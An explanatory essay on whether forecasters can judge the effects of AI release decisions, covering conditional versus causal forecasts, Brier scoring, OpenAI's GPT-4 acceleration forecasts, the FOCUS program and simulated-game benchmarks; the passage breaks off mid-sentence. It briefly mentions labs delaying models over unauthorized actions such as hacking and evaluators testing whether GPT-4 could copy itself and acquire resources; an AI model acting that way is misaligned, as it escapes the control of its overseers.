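# Can forecasters reliably judge the effects of AI release decisions?

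## What a forecast about a release decision claims, and how forecasts are scored

A release decision is an AI lab's choice about whether and when to make a model available, to whom, and with what safeguards and publicity. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In November, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to build better protections against misuse and against unauthorized actions such as hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such delays costly. Their benefits are harder to judge, because nobody can observe how the same model would have fared if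 it had been released on time.

Forecasters might be able to answer questions about the effects of a release. They put numerical probabilities on future events, and someone later scores those probabilities against what happened. OpenAI consulted forecasters before it released GPT-4 in 2023. How useful their skill is to a lab depends a good deal on the exact question, because several quite different questions about a release sound alike.

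### Four kinds of forecast

Suppose a lab has finished a model and can either release it now or delay it by six months. It wants to know the chance of a serious incident involving the model, such as a large cyberattack, within two years of today. The effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, as the statistician Paul Holland pointed out in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), so "the risk from releasing" has no definite size until someone says what the lab would do instead.

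An *unconditional forecast*, written P(Y), is the probability of the incident without assuming what the lab will decide, so it includes a guess about that decision. A high forecast can also make itself wrong, because it may lead the lab to add safeguards that prevent the incident. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the parallel example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing.

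A *conditional forecast*, P(Y | X), is the probability of the incident given that the lab delays, whatever made it delay. The forecaster may treat the delay as a clue about the model.

A *causal forecast*, P(Y | do X), is the probability of the incident if someone imposes the delay from outside. For instance, a regulator might order a six-month wait for every model without examining any of them, so the delay would not be evidence of how risky a particular model is. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

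A *counterfactual forecast* looks back. The lab released the model and an incident followed; would it have followed if the lab had waited?

Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, ranks three levels of causal question, which are seeing, doing and imagining, and argues that information from a lower level alone cannot answer a question at a higher one. For example, a shop's sales records do not show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because past high prices occurred under particular market conditions and customers responded to those conditions too.

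A lab choosing a release date needs the causal forecast, but forecasters who answer a question like "if the lab delays, will there be an incident?" are giving the conditional one. Medicine has the same difficulty. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (Lin, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) observes that ordinary clinical prediction models should not be interpreted causally, although doctors who use them to choose a treatment often need a causal interpretation.

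### How a delay can halve the risk and appear to double it

The two can differ enough to reverse the advice. In an invented example, a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous and is otherwise safe. The lab tests models before deciding whether to delay release, but the tests are imperfect, so it delays 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Compared with immediate release, a delay halves the chance of a serious incident in either case, from 40% to 20% if the model is dangerous and from 4% to 2% if it is safe.

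It is easiest to follow with 1,000 such models.

| | Dangerous | Safe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Models the lab delays | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Incidents among the delayed models | 48 | 1.4 | 49.4 |
| Models the lab releases at once | 60 | 630 | 690 |
| Incidents among the released models | 24 | 25.2 | 49.2 |
| Incidents if a regulator delayed every model | 60 | 14 | 74 |
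| Incidents if a regulator had every model released at once | 120 | 28 | 148 |

The correct conditional forecast is 49.4 / 310, or about 15.9%, given delay and 49.2 / 690, or about 7.1%, given release. The unconditional forecast is 98.6 incidents in 1,000, or 9.9%. The causal figures, in the last two rows, are 7.4% with delay and 14.8% with release. A lab that read the conditional forecasts as advice would conclude that waiting more than doubles the danger, and it would release the model. The forecasts are still correct. They differ from the causal figures because 77% of delayed models are dangerous, compared with 9% of released models, so a delay is mostly evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

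This is a *selection effect*: a gap between conditional and causal forecasts that arises because the choice itself reveals something about the world. The arithmetic for removing it is simple. Where Z stands for the hidden state, here dangerous or safe, Pearl gives the formula

P(Y | do X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z), summed over the values of Z.

The formula takes the risk in each state under the chosen option and weights it by how common that state is among all models, rather than among only the models that got that option. For delay, this gives 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%. The formula works only if nothing other than Z influences both the choice and the outcome, and Pearl notes that no data could confirm or refute that assumption in a set-up with this structure. A forecaster who gives a causal figure is relying on assumptions about how the lab decides as well as about the risk.

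Counterfactual claims require still more information. Suppose the lab released the model and an incident followed. The chance that the model was dangerous is now 24 / 49.2, or about 49%. If delay would only prevent some of the incidents that release would lead to, and never cause any itself, there is a 50% chance that the incident would have happened anyway. If chance would have played out independently in the delayed world, the figure is about 11%. Both assumptions fit every number in the table, so even a perfect set of causal forecasts can't determine how likely it is that the incident would have happened anyway.

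The two delays of 2026 have the same structure as the invented case. OpenAI held its model back because the model had grown more persistent at finishing tasks, and it had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Anthropic paused launches because it found that its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, were not yet good enough for more capable models. An outsider who hears of either delay learns that the lab found a problem in testing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers hold it back when something looks wrong. Holding it back in that case seems like the right policy, and when a lab follows that policy, its delays are evidence that something looked wrong.

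The bias can also go in the other direction. If careful labs delay more often and also have fewer incidents because they train their models better, conditional forecasts will make delay look more useful than it is. So a lab cannot fix the problem by adjusting its forecasts by a standard amount in one direction.

A lab can narrow the gap between conditional and causal forecasts by sharing what it knows. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), a paper on systems that plan actions, states that conditional and causal probabilities coincide when the predictor sees the full state and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome. In the example, forecasters who already know that the model is dangerous learn nothing more from a delay, so their conditional forecasts of 20% and 40% are also their causal forecasts. Outside forecasters without the test results are in a much worse position than a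 panel the lab has briefed.

### Brier scores, calibration and honesty

The usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 20% forecast that an incident will occur scores 0.04 if none does and 0.64 if one does, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Some authors put a minus sign in front of the Brier score so that higher is better.

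The attraction of the Brier score is that it is a *proper scoring rule*: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. Boeken and colleagues write the expected score for someone who reports f when the true probability is p as

(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so her expected score is lowest, and so best, when she reports her real opinion. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of an incident. If she says 20%, she expects a score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If she says 10%, perhaps to please the lab, she expects 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. If she says 0%, she expects 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

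Some rules that look just as reasonable lack this property. Suppose the organizers penalized her by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, instead of its square. If she believed the risk was 20%, reporting 20% would give her an average penalty of 0.32, while reporting 0% would give her only 0.20, so she would do best to report no risk. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a standard reference on the subject, call a rule *strictly* proper if only the honest report achieves the best expected score, and the Brier score meets this definition.

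Another merit of forecasts is *calibration*, which means that events given probability q happen with frequency q. The online notes *Proper Scoring Rules* use the example of snow, which should fall on 90% of the days for which the forecast gave a 90% chance. But a forecaster who said 9.9% for each of the 1,000 models above would be perfectly calibrated and would tell the lab nothing about which of them to worry about. So Gneiting and Raftery want forecasts to be as sharp as possible, meaning concentrated on particular outcomes, while staying calibrated.

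The second part of the formula, p(1 − p), matters for reading any table of scores because it depends on how predictable the event is, which the forecaster can't change. In the example, someone with exactly the right conditional forecasts would average 0.134 on delayed models and 0.066 on released ones. Her score would be about twice as bad on the delayed models, though she is equally skilled on both. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. Prediction tournaments meet that condition by design. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football tournaments in a university mathematics department where every entrant gives probabilities for each match.

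Tournaments also offer many matches, whereas a lab makes only a few major releases a year. One outcome is very weak evidence about which forecaster was right. If the true chance of an incident is 15%, a forecaster who said 7% will score better than one who said 15% whenever there is no incident, which is 85% of the time.

### The unobserved branch

More outcomes would fix that weakness, but they still would not let us score a forecast of the decision's effect. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of an incident at 15% if the lab releases now. For a six-month delay, one says 7% and the other says 30%. The lab releases. Both forecasters score 0.0225 if there is no incident and 0.7225 if there is one. They disagreed about whether delay would help or hurt, which was the only thing the lab wanted to know, and nothing that happens after the release can show who was right. The effect of the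 decision is the difference between the forecasts for the two options, but the forecast for delay can't be scored because the future in which the lab waited is an *unobserved branch*.

Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without the treatment, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He described two ways round it, both of which rest on untestable assumptions. One is to assume that the unit stays the same over time, as people do when they flick a light switch off and on and take the difference as its effect. This is a poor assumption for an AI model, because six months later its competitors and the defences against it will have changed. The other is to estimate an average effect over many units, some of which got one treatment and some the other, instead of the effect on a single unit. How the units came to get their treatments then matters a lot.

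For release decisions, a proper scoring rule can give worse scores to forecasts that correctly answer the lab's question. Suppose a forecaster covers all 1,000 models in the example and knows only whether the lab delayed each of them. If she gives the conditional figures, 15.9% and 7.1%, her average Brier score is about 0.087. If she gives the causal figures, 7.4% and 14.8%, it is about 0.094. Someone who ignored the decision and said 9.9% every time would get 0.089. So even over a long record of real decisions, the rule ranks the causal forecasts last, although they are the ones that answer the lab's question. The rule is working as intended, but it rewards accuracy about what happens after the lab's own choices, and those choices carry information about the models.

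### Knowledge, motive and checking

Whether a lab should rely on forecasters is therefore three questions, and evidence on one of them may say little about the others.

A forecaster can be very good at predicting incidents from past rates and current news without having any idea what six more months of safety work would change. A strong record on ordinary forecasting questions is some evidence of general judgment, but it doesn't measure how well the forecaster estimates the effects of a decision.

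Proper scoring gives forecasters a reason to report what they know when they make a single forecast, but that incentive can break down once forecasts influence the decision. Boeken and colleagues give an example in which one option has a 50% chance of a good outcome, another has 25%, and the decision-maker takes whichever gets the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first option, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25 because a 50% chance is hard to predict. If the forecaster falsely gives the first option 20%, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because it is about the option that wasn't taken. This happens even without a selection effect. One remedy is to pay forecasters according to how well the decision turns out. That removes their reason to push the decision-maker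 toward the worse option, but it still does not reward them for an accurate forecast about the rejected one.

Forecasts about the effects of a real release usually can't be checked. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) say in *ForecastBench-Sim* that real-world tests cannot ordinarily score causal forecasts because only one history happens. They instead use a simulated world, where they can copy the starting position, change one thing and run both branches.

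## The GPT-4 release: forecasters asked about delay and publicity

OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on the model's risks and safeguards that OpenAI published at the launch, describes in one short passage a forecasting exercise the company ran beforehand. OpenAI recruited forecasters to predict how changes to the timing of the release, the communication strategy and the method of commercialization might affect what it calls acceleration risk.

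### Acceleration risk

OpenAI uses the term *acceleration risk* for the danger that AI developers will race each other, leading to lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and the earlier arrival of powerful AI. The concern is about the whole industry, so a model could add to this risk without causing an incident itself. For example, its success might lead a rival to cut safety testing from six months to two.

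A release can speed up rivals by showing them what is possible and by attracting customers and investors. OpenAI separately evaluated GPT-4's effect on international stability and concluded that the most likely international effect was more demand for competing products in other countries. It also found many background conditions that could speed up AI development, including government innovation policies and informal sharing of know-how among scientists.

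In its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so OpenAI would need a forecast to know when the promise applied.

### What OpenAI published, and what it left out

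The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, and OpenAI names two: delaying GPT-4 by a further six months, and publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3, its predecessor from 2020. OpenAI describes the exercise as predicting the effects of "tweaking" the release, so it seems to have wanted causal forecasts rather than conditional ones, but that depends on how it worded the questions.

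OpenAI chose its experts by their numerical track records in competitive forecasting, and cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting*. The book is about *superforecasters*, people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, although OpenAI calls its recruits only "expert forecasters". Selecting by track record has the advantage that nobody qualifies through reputation or job title alone. But it doesn't require any knowledge of the AI industry, and the effect of a delay depends on how a few rival companies would react.

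OpenAI also cautions that a quiet publicity strategy can have limited effect, particularly when a product offers new abilities that are easy to use. It had learned this from "recent deployments", probably including ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. People who can try something impressive will tell others about it, whether or not the company advertises. The lesson is reasonable, but OpenAI never saw what a louder launch of the same product would have done, so it could not measure how much the quiet approach had achieved. The lesson is also compatible with the forecast, since quieter publicity could still help a little.

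The passage on acceleration leaves out most of what a reader would need to evaluate the forecasts.

| | What OpenAI published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | How it defined expertise | Their number and names |
| Questions | The three features of the release that it varied | The wording, and the "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk |
| Forecasts | That delay and quieter publicity would each reduce acceleration | Any probabilities, and any result on commercialization |
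| Size of the effects | Nothing | How much each change would help |
| Scoring | Nothing | Any plan to score the forecasts, or any later scores |

The most serious omission for a lab deciding what to do is the size of the effects. Suppose the indicator was whether some rival would rush out a competing model. A delay that lowered the chance from 50% to 20% might justify keeping a useful product from the public for half a year. A delay that lowered it only to 49% would also reduce acceleration, but would hardly justify the wait.

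OpenAI also doesn't disclose whether the forecasters had tried GPT-4 or seen its test results. Forecasters who had done neither would have been guessing how impressive rivals would find it. Readers therefore can't judge how much the forecasts prove, as they can for the tests described elsewhere in the card. In those tests, the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI lists some of the tasks and discloses that the group could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version.

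The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits four OpenAI employees with "acceleration forecasting": Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker. It names about 40 outside testers but not the forecasters consulted about the release. Kokotajlo, at least, had a forecasting record of his own. In 2021 he wrote a blog post predicting the next several years of AI, and OpenAI hired him about a year later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the post could almost pass for a history of those years. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts.

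OpenAI called its approach "still experimental" and planned to develop more reliable estimates. It does not appear to have published any.

### What OpenAI did next

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI then spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, and it gives acceleration risk as one reason for the wait. The forecasters were therefore considering a second delay, which would have moved the launch to about September 2023.

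OpenAI did not take the extra six months. Guzman (2023) reported the launch on the day it happened, in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*. The launch was not especially quiet either, since OpenAI offered the model through ChatGPT, which was already very popular, and worked with partner companies that were building on it.

OpenAI may have believed the forecasters and still thought that the benefit of waiting was too small. The company describes the launch as a balance between minimizing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment, but it doesn't explain how much weight it gave the forecasts. It also isn't clear whether the forecasts influenced the first six months of waiting. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing predictions that counted against its decision, since it could have left them out.

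Some of the forecasts might have been checkable. If timing, publicity and commercialization each had just two settings, there would be eight possible launches, and OpenAI could carry out only one. If the forecasters gave probabilities for that one, somebody could have scored them once the indicators were known. Both predictions that OpenAI published compare the actual launch with one of the other seven, which never happened, so nobody could check either prediction, even with all the missing numbers.

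### A question that could have been scored

Since OpenAI has not published its questions, here is an invented one with an indicator, a date and a condition:

*If OpenAI makes GPT-4 available to the public by March 31, 2023, will another developer publish a score of at least 86.4% on MMLU for one of its own language models by March 31, 2024?*

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, so the question is whether a rival would catch up with GPT-4 within about a year. To estimate the effect of delay, OpenAI would ask a second question with the same indicator and deadline, but forecasters would assume that GPT-4 first becomes available in September 2023.

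The shared deadline matters. If each question instead covered the 12 months after launch, the delayed version would run until September 2024, giving rivals six extra months to reach the score. Delay could then appear to speed rivals up even if it had slowed them down.

The wording would also have to specify who checks the score and whether rivals must take the test under the same conditions as GPT-4. Public forecasting sites had trouble with simpler questions about the same model. In June 2021, Barnett (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* The 37 forecasters' collective answer was August 21, 2022. GPT-4 finished training that month, but the question was about its announcement. Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous" on January 1, 2023, ten weeks before OpenAI announced the model. Another question, on the betting site Polymarket,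 was about how many parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) GPT-4 had. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) noted that GPT-4 had come out but OpenAI hadn't disclosed the figure. An indicator is only useful if somebody will publish it, and labs control much of the relevant information.

Suppose a forecaster answered 60% for the March launch and 50% for the September one, implying that delay would take 10 percentage points off the chance of a rival catching up. OpenAI launched in March, so the first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 if a rival reaches 86.4% in time and 0.36 if none does. The second forecast is void because OpenAI did not launch in September, so the 10-point difference is never tested.

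If the answer were "yes", we wouldn't know whether the rival would have reached the score anyway, since it might have started training its model before GPT-4 came out. Even if GPT-4 did speed it up, we wouldn't know whether the timing of the launch or the publicity was responsible. The release could also have done harm if the answer were "no", for example by bringing a rival's model forward from 2026 to late 2024, which wouldn't change the answer.

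Even a perfect measure of how fast rivals caught up would cover only part of acceleration risk. A rival might pass 86.4% after its most careful safety testing yet, or by skipping tests. To track safety standards, OpenAI could also have asked how long rivals waited between finishing a model and releasing it. But rivals don't always publish those dates, and a short wait could mean that testing had become more efficient.

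### Other labs' use of forecasters

No lab appears to have published a similar exercise since GPT-4, either in a system card or in a safety framework (a policy setting out what safeguards a lab will need as its models improve). Labs have continued to use forecasters, but the public examples are mostly about how AI will develop rather than how to release a particular model.

Google DeepMind hired the Swift Centre, a forecasting company, after developing a set of tests of AI capabilities. According to the Swift Centre's *Client Case Studies*, the forecasters predicted how future AI systems might perform on the tests and whether those capabilities would make AI a bigger global issue. DeepMind's staff could read the forecasters' analysis and question them as they worked, and a DeepMind paper included the final forecasts. These trend forecasts could help a lab plan when it will need stronger safeguards,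 but they did not compare different ways of releasing a model.

Google also has an internal prediction market called Gleangen, where employees forecast events that matter to the company. Its creator says in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* that it started in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that more than 10,000 employees had made more than 175,000 predictions, most of them secret because they concern Google's plans. Some may well have been about AI, because a former employee describes helping to forecast outcomes all over the company, "especially about AI", in FutureSearch's *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era*. None of these accounts connects the market to a decision about releasing a model.

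An internal market has one clear advantage over the panel that OpenAI recruited: some participants may know about the product and the reasons for a delay. Google Cloud has also examined the market's accuracy. It grouped the first 200 probability questions by the employees' consensus forecast at several points between six months and one week before the answers were known. This comparison can show how well calibrated the employees are, but not whether they can predict what a decision would change.

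Google Cloud recommends starting with short-term questions, such as how many customers will adopt a service next quarter instead of next year, because forecasters improve with feedback. This is sensible but harder to do for acceleration risk, since a rival's response to a new model may take a year or more to appear.

Even accurate forecasts may not influence decisions. Schwartz (2024), in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, describes how Gleangen, Google's internal prediction market, produced predictions but had difficulty turning them into something decision-makers could act on. For instance, a manager can't work out how to get a product back on schedule just from a forecast that it will probably miss its launch date. Anthropic has also built an internal market, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, but has not published any forecasts from it about a release.

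The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock co-founded, probably comes closest to advising on releases. It has worked with leading AI companies on the policies that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs, which can determine whether a company may release the model at all. The institute's leaders believe this work affected important decisions. The institute also asks forecasters to predict the effects of particular choices, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its chief executive has been disappointed by how often both experts and superforecasters underestimate progress on AI benchmarks, which is a reason to be cautious about questions like the one on MMLU. The institute keeps most details of its work with companies confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever advised on a particular launch or whether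 any such advice was good.

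## Counterfactual forecasts scored in simulated worlds

OpenAI's forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 further would reduce acceleration, but nobody can check this because OpenAI released it without that delay. In a computer simulation, researchers can run the same world with and without a change. They describe the world and the one change to forecasters, then score the forecasts against what happened in the altered run. Reciprocal scoring instead rewards forecasters for predicting the median answer of another skilled group.

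Most simulations involve chance, so researchers need many runs of each version to measure an effect precisely. In an invented example, a civilization in a strategy game ends up as the leading power in 70 of 100 ordinary runs, but in only 45 of 100 runs where it starts without its best farmland, a drop of 25 percentage points. A forecaster who predicted a 20-point drop was close, while one who predicted 60 points correctly expected a drop but greatly overestimated its size.

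An average like this estimates a causal effect. A strict counterfactual would also hold constant every chance event in one particular history, which is difficult even in a simulation. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, edited saved games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations expand, trade and fight over hundreds of turns. An edit can change how the game uses its random numbers, so a battle on the far side of the map may end differently just because it draws different numbers. They therefore compared each edited run with a fresh run of the unedited game instead of with the original history.

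### The Inca and the river

The main test of this method on people was the FOCUS program. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it because analysts rely on counterfactual judgments to learn from mistakes. Reviewers of an intelligence failure might conclude that analysts would have avoided it by double-checking an assumption, and the lesson may then become standard practice. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, hardly anyone had measured whether such judgments are accurate, so there was little evidence that the lessons were usually right.

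In the first round, which the news site Quartz described in 2020, four teams competed to forecast four simulations: the computer game Civilization V, with the computer playing every side; CritterWorld, in which species spread; a chess variant called ReconBlindChess; and PurplePox, a pandemic on a fictional island.

In one Civilization question, forecasters had to judge whether the Inca would still have ended up the strongest if the river around their capital had dried up at the very start. They received a 57-page report by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory on the 500-turn game, in which the Inca had become the leading power around turn 400 and were by far the strongest by the end.

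Two members of the superforecaster team approached the task differently. Ezra Karger, then a doctoral student in economics, began before he had read the report. The team could run 50 practice games with six civilizations each, which gave him 300 histories. He calculated how often a civilization's population at turn 150 fell into each of the ranges used in the questions. Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, started with the report and summarized it in about 200 words. Both methods take what forecasters call the *outside view*, which means looking at how things usually turn out before considering the details of a case.

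They turned to the river only after that. Neither had played Civilization before, so they searched online forums, questioned teammates who knew the game and argued about it on video calls. They also considered whether a dry river might help the Inca, since other civilizations might attack someone else if the Inca were weaker early on.

The practice games were good evidence about how civilizations usually fare, but to estimate the river's effect, the team relied much more on people who understood the rules.

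### How the teams did

Over a year, 30 superforecasters answered 100 questions of this kind. They finished first, winning three of the five rounds on Civilization V and every round on the other simulations.

| Team | Forecasters | Accuracy compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | Superforecasters | 0.6 standard deviations better |
| Raytheon BBN, a research firm | Volunteers from the public, trained in a set procedure | 0.37 standard deviations better |
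| Charles River Analytics, a research firm | People following a procedure for considering alternative explanations | About the same |
| Control group | Intelligence-studies students at Mercyhurst University, with no extra training | n/a |

Quartz does not specify whose scores the standard deviation describes. If it describes the control group's forecasters, and their scores follow a bell curve, the superforecasters' score would be better than about 73% of theirs, and Raytheon BBN's score would be better than about 64%. The superforecasters would have a solid lead, but many of the students would still have done better than the typical superforecaster.

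This is the best evidence so far that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to questions about what a change would do. Good Judgment had picked its forecasters for their record on world events, and most of what they had to forecast here was unfamiliar. OpenAI chose its forecasters for GPT-4 in much the same way. But the teams differed in procedure as well as talent, and the superforecasters had experienced Civilization players on their side and could consult epidemiologists. The result therefore doesn't show how much the people, methods and advice each contributed.

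It also doesn't show how accurate anybody was. A team can be well ahead of a group of students on questions where everyone did badly, and that may have happened in PurplePox. Forecasters saw data from a single county and had to predict what would have happened across the whole island if schools had closed early. The superforecasters were the most accurate team, yet Karger's main lesson was that pandemics are very hard to predict. Small errors about growth compound quickly. Cases that double every seven days multiply about 1,000-fold in ten weeks, while cases that double every eight days multiply only about 430-fold.

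Epidemiologists volunteered to advise the superforecasters, and both Rich and Karger found them very helpful. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who worked on the project, then asked the epidemiologists for their own forecasts. These were "way off", Mellers told Quartz, even though the epidemiologists knew the type of model behind PurplePox. Quartz gives no figures, and the volunteers may have spent much less time on their forecasts than a competing team did. Still, the episode suggests that an expert's knowledge can be more useful to a good forecaster than the expert's own forecast. This could be a reason for a lab to let forecasters question its engineers instead of choosing between the two groups.

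The program continued after this round, since later work from the Raytheon BBN and Charles River teams covers several new simulations. IARPA credits FOCUS with helping analysts work out how history would have differed if someone had acted differently. It reports that hundreds of people took part but gives no accuracy figures. Nobody appears to have published a full set of scores in a peer-reviewed journal, so the numbers in the table come from one news article about one round.

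### Teaching people to do it

Raytheon BBN's second place is encouraging for organizations that can't hire superforecasters, because its participants had no forecasting record. The company advertised in Dayton, Ohio, for people willing to spend 40 hours over two weeks. They weren't an average sample of the public, since the company tested applicants' intelligence and personality and turned away those below a cutoff.

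They worked through eight steps that alternated between individual and group work. Each person took the outside view alone, and then the team met to compare how they had reached their conclusions. They next looked at similar cases and thought about causes on their own, and met again. Alice Leung, one of the researchers, explained that people who start by brainstorming together sometimes agree too soon.

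Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, describe a version called IMPACT, which they used on a different set of simulations. Participants had an hour of training on their simulation and three on the method. They then worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days, answering 18 questions about three altered histories. For each question, they first noted what had actually happened and which outcomes were possible. Each person then drew up a causal model with at least five factors, recorded the direction and size of each factor's influence, and made a forecast. Finally, the team discussed its disagreements and everyone revised.

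The researchers then tried different ways of combining the forecasts. Including each person's earlier forecasts along with the final one worked best, even though people had thought longer about the final one and had heard their teammates' arguments. Giving more weight to people who had been more accurate about what happened in the unaltered game made the team's forecasts slightly worse. This seems to conflict with the superforecasters' success, which suggests that people who are accurate on ordinary questions are also good at counterfactual ones. But the differences between the methods were tiny and could easily be due to chance. A few questions about a game are also a much weaker test of skill than the years of forecasts that qualify someone as a superforecaster.

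The Charles River team had a different theory of what goes wrong, which its scientist Ashley McDermott explains in Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum*: biases can lead analysts to follow a single line of reasoning, set by what they have already seen. The team therefore designed a procedure to produce more and better hypotheses. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) lists its five stages: gathering information, generating several possible paths, setting out the problem visually, reasoning about the paths, and making a forecast. Trewhitt, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *HyWorM*, added software that adjusts the prompts and the release of new evidence to widen or narrow an analyst's attention. They expected this to improve forecasts, but did not report whether it did.

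A 2023 experiment by researchers who included members of this team tested the theory more directly. Participants considered how the West African Ebola outbreak and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 might have gone differently. One group received a summary followed by four batches of information in random order, instead of the full description at once. Another group took the perspectives of a healthcare professional, an economist and a legislator. A third did both, and a control group did neither. The methods led people to come up with more hypotheses and more varied ones, as intended, but did not make their forecasts more accurate.

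Nobody can rerun the Ebola outbreak, so the researchers must have measured accuracy on questions with known answers, which may have missed improvements in reasoning about alternatives. But the result fits the first round of FOCUS, in which the Charles River team did no better than the untrained students. A longer list of ways a delay might matter helps only if someone can judge how likely and how large each effect is. A lab that asks its forecasters for detailed reasoning may get a more impressive report without getting more accurate estimates.

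### Language models in an edited game

Karger later helped create a similar test for AI, ForecastBench-Sim (Lee et al., June 2026). Language models read a report on a game of Freeciv after 60 turns and answer questions about later turns, up to turn 270. The sample report has about 300 lines of text and six maps. It shows a civilization called Komi with 19 cities, and one question is whether Komi will have more than 25 at turn 240.

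The benchmark has three kinds of question. Unconditional questions are about a game that nobody interferes with. Observational questions, which Lee and colleagues have not yet released, would call for conditional forecasts, such as how often a civilization that becomes a republic goes on to have more than 25 cities. Interventional questions call for causal forecasts, such as what happens after the researchers edit the saved game to make the civilization a republic. The last two answers could differ because of a selection effect: civilizations usually need the right technology to become republics, and those that do it by themselves may already be doing well.

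Lee and colleagues tried two interventions: switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They measured each model's *intervention gain*, or how much closer its forecast gets to the outcome in the edited game when the model is told about the edit. Suppose a model gives Komi a 40% chance of passing 25 cities, raises this to 60% when told that Komi has become a republic, and Komi does pass 25 in the edited game. The Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.16, a gain of 0.20. The average gain was positive for all nine models in the main comparison, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

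A model can score a positive gain without correctly predicting the effect of the edit. If Komi would have passed 25 cities in the unedited game too, the change of government made no difference to the answer, but the model would still have gained 0.20 for raising its forecast. To test whether a model can predict an effect, researchers have to compare the predicted difference between the two games with the actual difference.

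The placebo check has a similar limit. Lee and colleagues gave one model, Claude Opus 4.5, a condition that changed nothing, to test whether the word "if" alone would change its forecasts. Its Brier score hardly moved, at 0.165 compared with 0.169 without any condition. With the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. The model was clearly reacting to the content of the condition, but its forecasts got much worse. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25.

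Some models were worse than that even on the ordinary questions, where average scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models could read the reports almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in forecasting. These models date from 2025, and newer ones forecast considerably better.

Ten members of the public also answered 24 ordinary questions about cities, technologies and treasuries in two of the games. They divided their probability among five ranges, and Lee and colleagues scored them with a version of the Brier score for numerical questions, on which lower is again better. Individuals averaged 0.171 and the group's combined forecast scored 0.154, both slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by putting 20% on every range. This was only a trial run with few people and questions, but it shows how hard these questions are for people without training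 or practice games.

### Direction and size

Li and colleagues built a larger Freeciv test, with 475 worlds, that measures effects directly. They continue a saved game four times: unedited, unedited again as a check, with a real edit, and with a placebo edit that should have little or no effect. The 11 types of edit include changing a civilization's treasury, its attitude to its neighbors or the frequency of natural disasters. Each model forecasts the game with and without the edit, and the difference between the two forecasts is its predicted effect.

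Their score for the size of effects is called *capture*:

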